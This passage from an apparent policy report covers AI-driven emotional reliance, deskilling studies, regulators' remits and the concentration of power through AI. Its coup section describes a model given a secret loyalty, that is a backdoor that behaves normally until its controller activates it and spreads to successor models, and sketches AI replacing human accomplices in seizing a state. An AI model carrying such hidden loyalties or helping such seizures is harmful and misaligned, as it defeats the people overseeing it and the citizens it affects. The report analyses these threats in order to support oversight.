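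*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence on emotional reliance, a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned participants to them. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily.

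The warmer versions lost some of their appeal over the month, but their users reported more sadness when conversations ended. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

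One of the trial's measures comes close to epistemic dependence. Participants rated how far they acted on the AI's advice, used its information or wanted to bring it their problems. Those assigned to discuss personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those assigned to discuss politics, and the gap widened over the four weeks. The trial did not test whether participants could have judged the advice without the AI, and it set how often they talked to the model. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a controlled study that let people choose how much they used a chatbot, heavier users fared worse whichever version they had. Chatbots may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used chatbots more.

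*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do outside experiments, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them with few changes, and came back for the next one.

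About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Such cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who sent feedback could explain the rise.

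Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one. Privacy rules also confined the researchers to one transcript at a time. This is a greater limitation for studying dependence, because they could not see whether a user who asked for explanations in January wanted only answers by June. They also do not count every lost skill as disempowering, such as when a navigator forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation. This is sensible for their purposes, but it leaves out what happens when the satellite signal fails.

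### What happens to skills that people delegate

The most direct evidence on professional skill comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals record how often doctors find growths in the bowel. In a Polish study, experienced doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI detection came into routine use and 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats this result as only a signal, because other things may have changed over the same period. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports published objections that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced growths.

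A Norwegian trial then found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

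| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But with so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a fairly large loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error covers anything from a fall to roughly 23 per cent to a rise to roughly 31 per cent. AI also hadn't measurably helped them while they used it, so they had little reason to depend on it. Taking away a more helpful tool might do more damage.

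Experiments outside medicine can include more people but tend to be short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. The first experiment showed a much wider gap, but it excluded weak performers mainly from the group without AI.

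How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. They chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. The session took about 15 minutes, and the researchers did not retest anyone a week or a year later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which surveys this and similar experiments, concludes that they do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

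Trials of AI tutors last longer, and their results conflict. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped lecturers design AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that ask questions before giving answers. They randomly assigned 55 classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores in supervised exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

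The result is strong evidence against the idea that AI always weakens learning. Li and colleagues contrast it with earlier trials of standard tools, including *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which university students with access to an AI tutor did worse. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found marginal gains in a delayed mathematics test when AI was part of a programme that required students to master each step.

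But even the trial by Li and colleagues can't show whether AI as a whole has made students more or less capable. Students in the comparison classes could still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compared a well-designed tool with whatever students were already doing. It also followed courses for a term at a time and mostly covered applied science and mathematics.

Long-term dependence may begin with people who never learn a skill. The experienced doctors in Poland and Norway had learned to find polyps before AI could do it for them. A doctor who trains with AI from the first day has no earlier skill to lose, so a study that compares each doctor with their own past would show no loss. Researchers would have to compare successive generations on the same task.

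### When everyone asks the same few sources

A society can become more prone to error even as each of its members becomes better informed. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question. They read different sources, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If all 101 instead follow the same AI model, which is right 90 per cent of the time, each person will be right more often, but the majority will be wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of about 2 per cent.

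The example makes the world before AI look better than it was, since people who read the same newspaper also share its errors. If the model were right 99 per cent of the time, the majority would do slightly better than before, though people would have even less reason to keep checking it.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would have matched a third of the time. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a weaker check than it seems. However, the study did not measure what the models' users came to believe.

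Professionals who rely on the same source may also repeat its errors. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when AI gave them a wrong suggestion, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. He also cites an outside check of a sepsis warning system already in use in hospitals, which scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If many hospitals buy the same weak system, their patients are exposed to the same mistakes.

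AISI's comparison of chatbots with internet searches measured average knowledge, so it can't show how far a population shares its errors. Two groups can have the same average even if the members of one are wrong about different things and the members of the other are all wrong about the same thing. Surveys of trust show how widespread shared errors could be. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that 67 per cent of respondents trusted language models for information about health. But measuring trust doesn't show whether people can still check the answers, or how many of them rely on the same model.

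### Regulators divide the field by age, content and profession

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly for social media and search engines. In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom said the Act also covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites, can produce pornography, or let users share the chatbot's output with one another. A chatbot that does none of these things and talks to one user at a time can fall outside the Act.

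Where the Act does apply, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can impose these fines for illegal content and material harmful to children, such as encouragement of self-harm. It has no similar power over a lawful chatbot that gives an adult poor pension advice, or good advice that leaves them unable to understand their own pension.

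Ofcom also has a less well-known duty to promote media literacy, which Parliament extended in 2023 to include helping people judge whether online material is reliable and accurate. Ofcom regularly surveys how adults use media, including whether they can recognise advertisements among search results. This duty is more relevant to epistemic dependence than Ofcom's power to fine companies. But under it Ofcom can only encourage and inform the public, and surveys of media habits don't show whether an accountant can still find an error in a forecast.

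In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The inquiry can reveal what companies know about emotional reliance, but it focuses on young people and companionship.

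The FTC can also act when a company exaggerates what its AI can do. It took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The case was about deception, and a company that honestly described an excellent robot lawyer would not be deceiving anyone, even if its customers never learned to read a contract.

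Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. National authorities enforce both bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The bans could cover some of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, but not a tool that people come to depend on simply because it is useful.

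The EU's Digital Services Act is better suited to shared sources. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic debate, elections, public health and mental well-being. Independent auditors check their work, and approved researchers can ask for data. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission began to examine whether the strictest rules should apply to it.

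The law's categories don't fit chatbots well, because a private conversation is neither a public post nor a list of search results. Each company also assesses only its own service. If five chatbots gave the same wrong answer about a vaccine, each company might find a small error in its own product, and none would have to report that the five errors were the same.

Education authorities are responsible for skills, but mainly young people's. In January 2026, England's Department for Education revised its safety standards for AI products in schools, which now cover pupils' cognitive development as well as harmful content. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, oversees the conditions in which pupils are assessed. In the United States, states and school districts control what schools teach. The EU leaves the curriculum to national governments, but its AI Act treats systems that mark work or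 decide admissions as high-risk. Those rules concern whether the system judges pupils fairly, so a system could comply fully even if a pupil using it stopped thinking for herself.

Some medical regulators oversee products, while others oversee doctors. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration regulate software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot that makes no medical claims can fall outside their rules even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The General Medical Council licenses British doctors and normally confirms every five years that they are fit to practise. It relies on appraisals and does not routinely test how well doctors who use AI can work without it.

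Aviation offers a stronger precedent because its regulator treated a working machine as a threat to human skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that constant use of autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft, and urged them to encourage flying by hand. Airline pilots must also pass regular tests in the air or in a simulator, and the agency can ground those who fail.

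None of these bodies is responsible for the accountant's dependence on AI. She is an adult, the AI's answers are lawful and usually right, and no regulator tests whether she could work without them. The same is true of most people who use AI at work, including officials who approve its decisions without reading them.

### Measuring skills without monitoring beliefs

A government has good reason to hesitate before measuring how AI affects citizens' beliefs. Officials would need a list of correct answers to decide whether a chatbot had misled people about immigration or taxes, and the government is a party to the dispute on many political questions. Official advice can also be wrong, and if officials treated it as the truth in a survey, they would count well-founded doubt as an error.

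Even a body with a limited task can lose public trust quickly. The US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, suspended it within a month after critics accused it of policing speech, and abolished it that August. Kyle's decision to exclude freedom of speech from the British institute's focus avoids the same dispute.

Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million chats because Anthropic already held them, and they used a tool that hid individual users' words. A further objection to a government demanding similar access is that people might stop asking chatbots about debt, illness or how to vote, even if officials promised to look only at totals.

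Measuring skills avoids most of this. A public body could ask a random sample of adults to work out the cost of a loan, summarise a tenancy agreement, or find the mistake in an AI-written answer about a medicine dose. These tasks have right answers that do not depend on politics. The survey could also record whether people open a source before accepting a claim, without asking what they think of the claim.

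The OECD already does part of this work. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving among people aged 16 to 65, and its latest round covered 31 countries and economies. But the survey runs only about once a decade, which is too infrequent for a technology that changes every few months. The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy in 2029.

A good survey would have to prevent people from using AI during the test. Li and colleagues had to exclude ten classes from their analysis of learning because they could not be sure that students had taken their exams without it. Scores that people achieve with AI are a poor substitute for such a test. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), those scores overstated how well people later did alone.

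The sample would also have to be large. If 60 per cent of adults could do a task unaided, an annual survey of 2,000 people would reliably detect a year-on-year fall of about four percentage points. Detecting a fall of two points would take more than 9,000 people each year. Testing the same people repeatedly would allow a smaller sample, but they would get better with practice.

Measuring skills still involves politics, because someone has to decide which skills matter. Few people would want the state to worry about people losing the ability to navigate by the stars. A reasonable rule would be to concentrate on the skills people need to notice an AI's mistakes or to keep essential services running when it fails. An independent statistical agency could choose the tasks in public and keep them the same from year to year.

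Reliance on shared sources has to be measured differently, and this need not involve private beliefs either. The test for overlapping errors in job applications and benefit claims would also work for factual questions, alongside a survey of which models people and organisations use. Political questions would still be contentious, but there would be plenty of others to test, such as those about medicine doses, benefit rules and engineering calculations.

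### Partial owners and the adults between them

Persuasion and emotional reliance each have several partial owners. AISI measures both and publishes the results, Ofcom and the FTC can act on some harms to children, and European authorities can punish manipulation. The table applies the four conditions to the two effects that fully count as epistemic dependence.

| | Measures it | Reports on it | Can act on it | Answers for the result |
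|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' skills | National tests and exams, without isolating AI's effect | Education authorities publish results | Education authorities set curricula and rules for exams | Ministers or local authorities, for standards in general |
| Clinicians' skills | Some medical registries record performance | Varies by country and specialty | Employers and licensing bodies | Hospitals and individual clinicians, but no named body for the profession's unaided skill |
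| Other adults' skills | The OECD about once a decade; Ofcom surveys media habits | Both publish | Governments can fund adult education, but no regulator has a specific power | No named body |
| Shared sources | Academic studies, with no regular official measure | No regular official report | The European Commission, for the large services it designates | Companies answer for their own services, but nobody for errors they share |

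Education ministers come closest to being responsible for people's dependence on AI. They already have exam results, control policy and answer to a parliament, so they mainly lack evidence of how much of any change is due to AI. In medicine, Norway's trial used a national registry that already recorded how often doctors found polyps. Any country with a similar registry could check whether doctors were losing skill, at little extra cost, if hospitals also recorded when doctors used AI and occasionally asked them to work without it.

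The AI Security Institute (AISI) could do more of the measuring for other adults. Its Societal Resilience team plans to map which groups use advanced AI and for which tasks, including uses that employers have not approved. But in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI limits its work on society to effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves aside more diffuse economic ones. A slow loss of skill among people who use last year's models fits poorly within that limit. AISI also has no power over employers, schools or chatbots.

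In Britain, Ofcom would be the more natural body to take responsibility for adults' ability to check what AI tells them, because it has the permanent survey, a legal duty to promote media literacy and an obligation to report to Parliament. It would need a wider duty that covered private chatbots and required it to test people's skills directly. However, it could not restore those skills by issuing fines, and ministers would still hold the power to fund adult education or require practice without AI at work.

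## Does anyone own the concentration of power through AI?

A government gains little when its citizens lose their jobs or can no longer check a loan agreement. But when AI concentrates power, the government that would have to act may be the one gaining that power.

AI could concentrate power in three main ways. A few companies might control the leading models, the chips that run them and the cloud services that rent out computing power. A small group might use AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need to take over a state. And a government might use AI to gain leverage over its citizens or other countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as different patterns with a similar outcome, in which individuals have less say. Responsibility for them is split, however, between competition authorities, which deal with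 companies, and the courts, auditors and parliamentary committees that oversee the state.

Concentration of power through AI need not end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Much therefore depends on whether the bodies that could correct the concentration can detect it.

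### What competition authorities have done

The worry about companies starts with increasing returns to scale, which help large AI developers grow larger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that such concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse once established. That claim is too strong on the evidence so far, since Anthropic, founded in 2021, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, founded in 2023, both became leading developers within a few years. But new developers often rent computing power from one of a few large cloud companies, which may also be their investors and competitors.

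*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a lead could also widen without any unfair conduct if growth speeds up. Suppose two companies follow the same growth path six months apart. If each doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as large as the follower. But if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, the leader is about 1.4 times as large after 12 months, twice as large after 18 and 2.8 times as large after 21.

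Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first approached AI through merger law. It can review a deal that gives one company at least "material influence" over another, and block it if it would substantially lessen competition. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA ruled on five partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers and blocked none. In the last ruling, on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control. The CMA could act only on a change in Microsoft's influence, so it had no new merger to investigate.

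The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA a newer power that does not depend on a merger. The CMA can give a large company "strategic market status" in a digital activity where it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. It can then set rules for the company's conduct and fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking them. The CMA gave Google this status for its search business in October 2025, including the AI-written answers but not the Gemini assistant.

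In October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft's business software as well. It must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The case covers barriers to switching, the bundling of products and the prospects of rivals to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). One possible remedy would make it easier for outside developers to connect their products to Microsoft's (Telecompaper, *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft*, 2026). On the day of the proposal, the CMA also said that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud companies, could do more to help customers switch provider or use several at once (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026).

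In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department share responsibility for competition law. Under the Sherman Act, a company illegally monopolises a market only if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals. Growing by selling a better product is lawful. Under the Clayton Act, the two agencies can also challenge mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

In January 2025, staff at the FTC (2025) reported on the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies some rights over their partners and committed the developers to spending much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that this could make it costly for developers to switch cloud providers, but their report was a study, not a legal case.

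The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers concerns potential harm to consumers, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* on 30 September that the agency had opened the investigation earlier in the year and would probably demand information within weeks. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation could lead to better products without making any developer less powerful.

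The Justice Department has affected AI mainly through its search monopoly case against Google. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or Gemini assistant. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition to search. The department had asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

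The European Commission has gone furthest on cloud computing. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it can name a large platform a "gatekeeper" and hold it to a fixed list of duties without first proving an abuse. On 25 June 2026 it announced a preliminary view that AWS and Microsoft Azure should both be gatekeepers (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

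Neither AWS nor Azure meets the DMA's usual tests for size and user numbers. According to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), the Commission relied instead on their large, long-standing customer bases and the cost of leaving. The Commission also said that both services keep much of the new demand for AI computing inside their own ecosystems. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. They could not favour their own products, and would have to make their services work with those of rivals and let customers move their data. Fines can reach 10 per cent of global sales, or 20 per cent for repeat breaches. The Commission had planned to decide in November but had not done so by 6 December, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026).

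### A company that breaks no competition law

All these cases are about switching, bundling and access for rivals. They may limit companies' political power as a side effect, but that power can grow even in a market that looks healthy.

Suppose ten companies each sell a tenth of a country's AI services. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Here the total is 1,000, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. One company then wins open tenders to supply the tax office, the police, the courts and the army. It cuts its prices by 30 per cent a year and makes fewer mistakes than its rivals. Government work is a small part of the market, so the company's share rises only to 12 per cent and the total to about 1,004.

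Five years later, the police and the tax office would struggle to function for a week without this company. Although it has threatened nobody, ministers consult it before they draft any law on AI and hesitate to enforce privacy rules against it.

Merger law would not apply because the company has made no acquisitions. Its 12 per cent market share is far too small to amount to monopoly power under the Sherman Act, and American courts treat low prices as illegal only when a company sells below cost and can expect to recover its losses later. The CMA might get further by defining the activity narrowly, as the supply of AI to government, and finding entrenched market power there. It could then order the company to make switching easier. The DMA fits less well because it covers gateways between businesses and their customers, and this company's leverage is over ministries.

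Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers would still help, because an agency that can change supplier in a month has less reason to fear its current one. Competition law would also apply if the company bought its closest rival or tied its models to its own cloud service. But no authority in this example could act on the ministers' deference itself, and the company's lower prices would count in its favour.

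This limit is useful because economic tests restrain the authority as well as the company. If officials could break up a company because it had too much political influence, a government could use the same power against a company that criticised it.

British media law shows that legislators can write a political test without giving regulators unlimited discretion. A minister can intervene in a merger of news organisations to protect plurality, meaning a sufficient number of separate owners, regardless of the merger's effect on prices. Ofcom and the CMA publish advice before the minister decides. But the test applies only to mergers, so it would not cover a chatbot company that grew on its own until it answered most of a country's political questions. The EU's Digital Services Act can apply without a merger. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports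 that the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act in August 2026. OpenAI must therefore assess the service's risks to elections and civic debate, but not its own influence over ministers.

### Disclosing control without judging it

Securities law requires companies to disclose who controls them, but it does not address whether those people should have that control. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026, setting out its plan to sell shares to the public, is an example.

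Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes two centres of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a holding company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

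American law requires a company to disclose such arrangements so that investors can decide what its shares are worth. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the disclosure, and the prospectus must state that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. Supporters of the structure can argue that it lets Anthropic turn down profitable but dangerous work without fear of its shareholders. Critics can reply that seven founders and a few trustees would direct a technology that affects people who never chose them. The commission has no duty to settle this argument, because its job is to protect investors. That job does not cover someone who owns no shares but has a benefit claim that Claude helps to assess.

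The filing also describes votes, but these may matter less for political power than access to the company's best unreleased models and the authority to change their instructions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI companies may develop intelligence analysis and cyberweapon capabilities traditionally associated with states, for internal use and without the accompanying democratic checks.

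### How AI could replace a coup's accomplices

Tom Davidson, who doubts much of the argument for gradual disempowerment, takes a sudden seizure of power more seriously. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that people who seize a state need many others to help them or stand aside. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or quietly fail to carry it out. If AI does their jobs, whoever controls the AI needs far fewer people to cooperate.

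Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could concentrate power. A head of state might openly insist that military and government AI obey his orders, and justify each step by the need for speed. Someone inside an AI company might instead give a model a secret loyalty, so that it serves customers normally until the person it is loyal to needs it. The model could pass this loyalty on to successors it helped to build, and an army that bought the model would get the loyalty too. Power could also come from exclusive access. If AI took over most AI research, one company's internal models might pull far ahead, giving its leaders the equivalent of a huge staff of expert planners, hackers and propagandists that nobody else could match.

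In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on his power. An elected leader starts with an advantage because soldiers and officials are used to obeying him, and their AI replacements would probably obey him too.

An illegal plan is less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

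Real accomplices don't decide independently, so the calculation exaggerates how much protection comes from needing many of them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups succeed when plotters convince other soldiers that the outcome is already settled. Small groups have taken over countries this way without AI. An automated force would remove the need to convince anyone, which is a large change, though smaller than the calculation suggests.

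Critics can object that armies still consist mostly of people, and that generals have strong reasons to distrust a weapon that one politician controls. The plan also needs AI that reliably does what the plotters want. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotters may hand the state to it. That risk makes the plotters less likely to succeed, but it doesn't make the attempt any safer for everyone else.

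Developers can also train models to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, for example, instruct it to refuse, on the reasoning that such seizures have always needed the cooperation of many people. This training protects against an ordinary customer, but less so against someone who can retrain the model.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, that several parties have access to the most powerful capabilities, and that armies avoid depending on one supplier. Someone worried about a coup wants more than one group to have powerful AI. This may conflict with a security-focused remit, because an institute worried about cyberattacks wants fewer people to have an AI that can break into power stations. Giving several branches of government access without releasing the model to the public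 would partly address both concerns.

### Who would notice?

Election regulators monitor political money and campaign material. Britain's Electoral Commission can investigate donations and spending by parties and campaigners, and the US Federal Election Commission has a similar role in federal elections. In 2023 advocates asked the US commission for new rules on deepfakes. It declined in September 2024, saying the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied regardless of the technology. Leading the Future, a campaign group, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The commission's published records can show how much AI companies and their executives give to such groups, but not whether a ministry has become unable to work without a donor's product.

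Lobbying rules have a similar gap. American companies that employ lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on. Britain's register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and top officials for clients, so an AI company's own staff can lobby without appearing on it.

Defence committees can summon ministers and generals, and those in Congress also write the laws that authorise military spending. They have paid close attention to AI. *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee report, examined human control of AI weapons and compliance with the laws of war. A Commons defence committee report of January 2025 was mainly about how Britain's armed forces could adopt AI faster. Neither committee set out to examine whether a small group could use automated forces against its own country, and no committee in Congress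 appears to have held an inquiry on that subject.

Intelligence committees can see secret material, which any inquiry into hidden loyalties would probably need. But Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee relies on the Cabinet Office for its staff and money. In 2025 the committee complained that this threatened its ability to oversee the government.

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside American agencies and report to both Congress and the agency's head. An inspector general could ask who has authority to change an army's AI systems. But their position is insecure. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

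Outsiders can at least see how widely the American government uses AI. Its April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses across the executive branch, about half in operation or on trial, according to *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The count doesn't show how many human approvals each use has replaced, and it treats a scheduling tool the same as a system that selects people for investigation.

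Courts have done more than any of these bodies to limit governments' use of AI on citizens, but they can act only when somebody brings a case. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, knew that cameras had probably scanned his face. People under secret surveillance may never find out, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers and campaigners who could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

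In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The department had applied the label after Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were fighting over whether a private company or an elected government should set limits on military AI, but the judge did not have to decide that, because the case was about whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully.

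The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain forms of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treat them badly as a result. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a coup would most likely begin. National governments remain responsible for those areas.

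*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that automated law enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI, and that perfect enforcement could obstruct reform. For example, many countries repealed their laws against homosexuality after generations of people had broken them. If the police had detected every breach, few people could have lived openly enough to change public opinion.

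Even fewer bodies oversee the leverage AI gives one country over others. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that the US government could decide whether a leading AI product stayed on the market. Foreign governments that depend on such a product can complain or build their own, but American oversight bodies have no duty to protect them.

### Are constitutional checks enough?

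A natural objection is that constitutions already exist to prevent tyranny. In a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the interviewer told Rose Hadshar that the more detailed stories of a company's executives using AI to take over could begin to feel like science fiction, and asked whether checks and balances would not prevent this. Elections, independent courts, federal states and a free press do not require officials to understand how a language model works, and they have survived the telegraph, nuclear weapons and the computer, all of which strengthened central governments.

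O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, reply that checks designed in an earlier technological era may depend on assumptions that AI will overturn. Presidents rely on human subordinates, who have interests and consciences of their own, to carry out their orders. The law forbids many orders, but part of its practical force comes from people refusing to carry them out, since a court can declare an order illegal but has no army to stop it.

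Rozenshtein (2025) made a similar argument in a lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. DiNapoli (2026) quotes him as saying that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". The Law and Technology Workshop's (2025) summary of his argument lists five ways AI could strengthen a president. Four are emergency powers to manage AI crises, near-perfect automated enforcement, AI-driven propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. The fifth, as DiNapoli describes it, is that a president could at last control the whole executive branch directly, as some American lawyers believe the constitution intends.

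In a famous case of military refusal, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. He was only one person in the chain of command, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could permit that kind of disobedience.

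But officials who drag their feet over an illegal order can do the same with a lawful one that voters supported, and President Trump's supporters have long complained of this. An obedient machine could make government more democratic if the person giving orders had won an election and stayed within the law. The danger is losing the human refusals that enforce those conditions. AI systems built to refuse clearly unlawful orders could preserve some of that protection, provided that the president could not have the refusals removed.

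On balance, the view that existing checks suffice holds up while people still do most of the state's work. It becomes weaker as AI replaces them, and it is weakest where AI replaces the police and the army. Citizens would also be less able to resist by refusing to work, since a general strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

### Why a single owner could be dangerous

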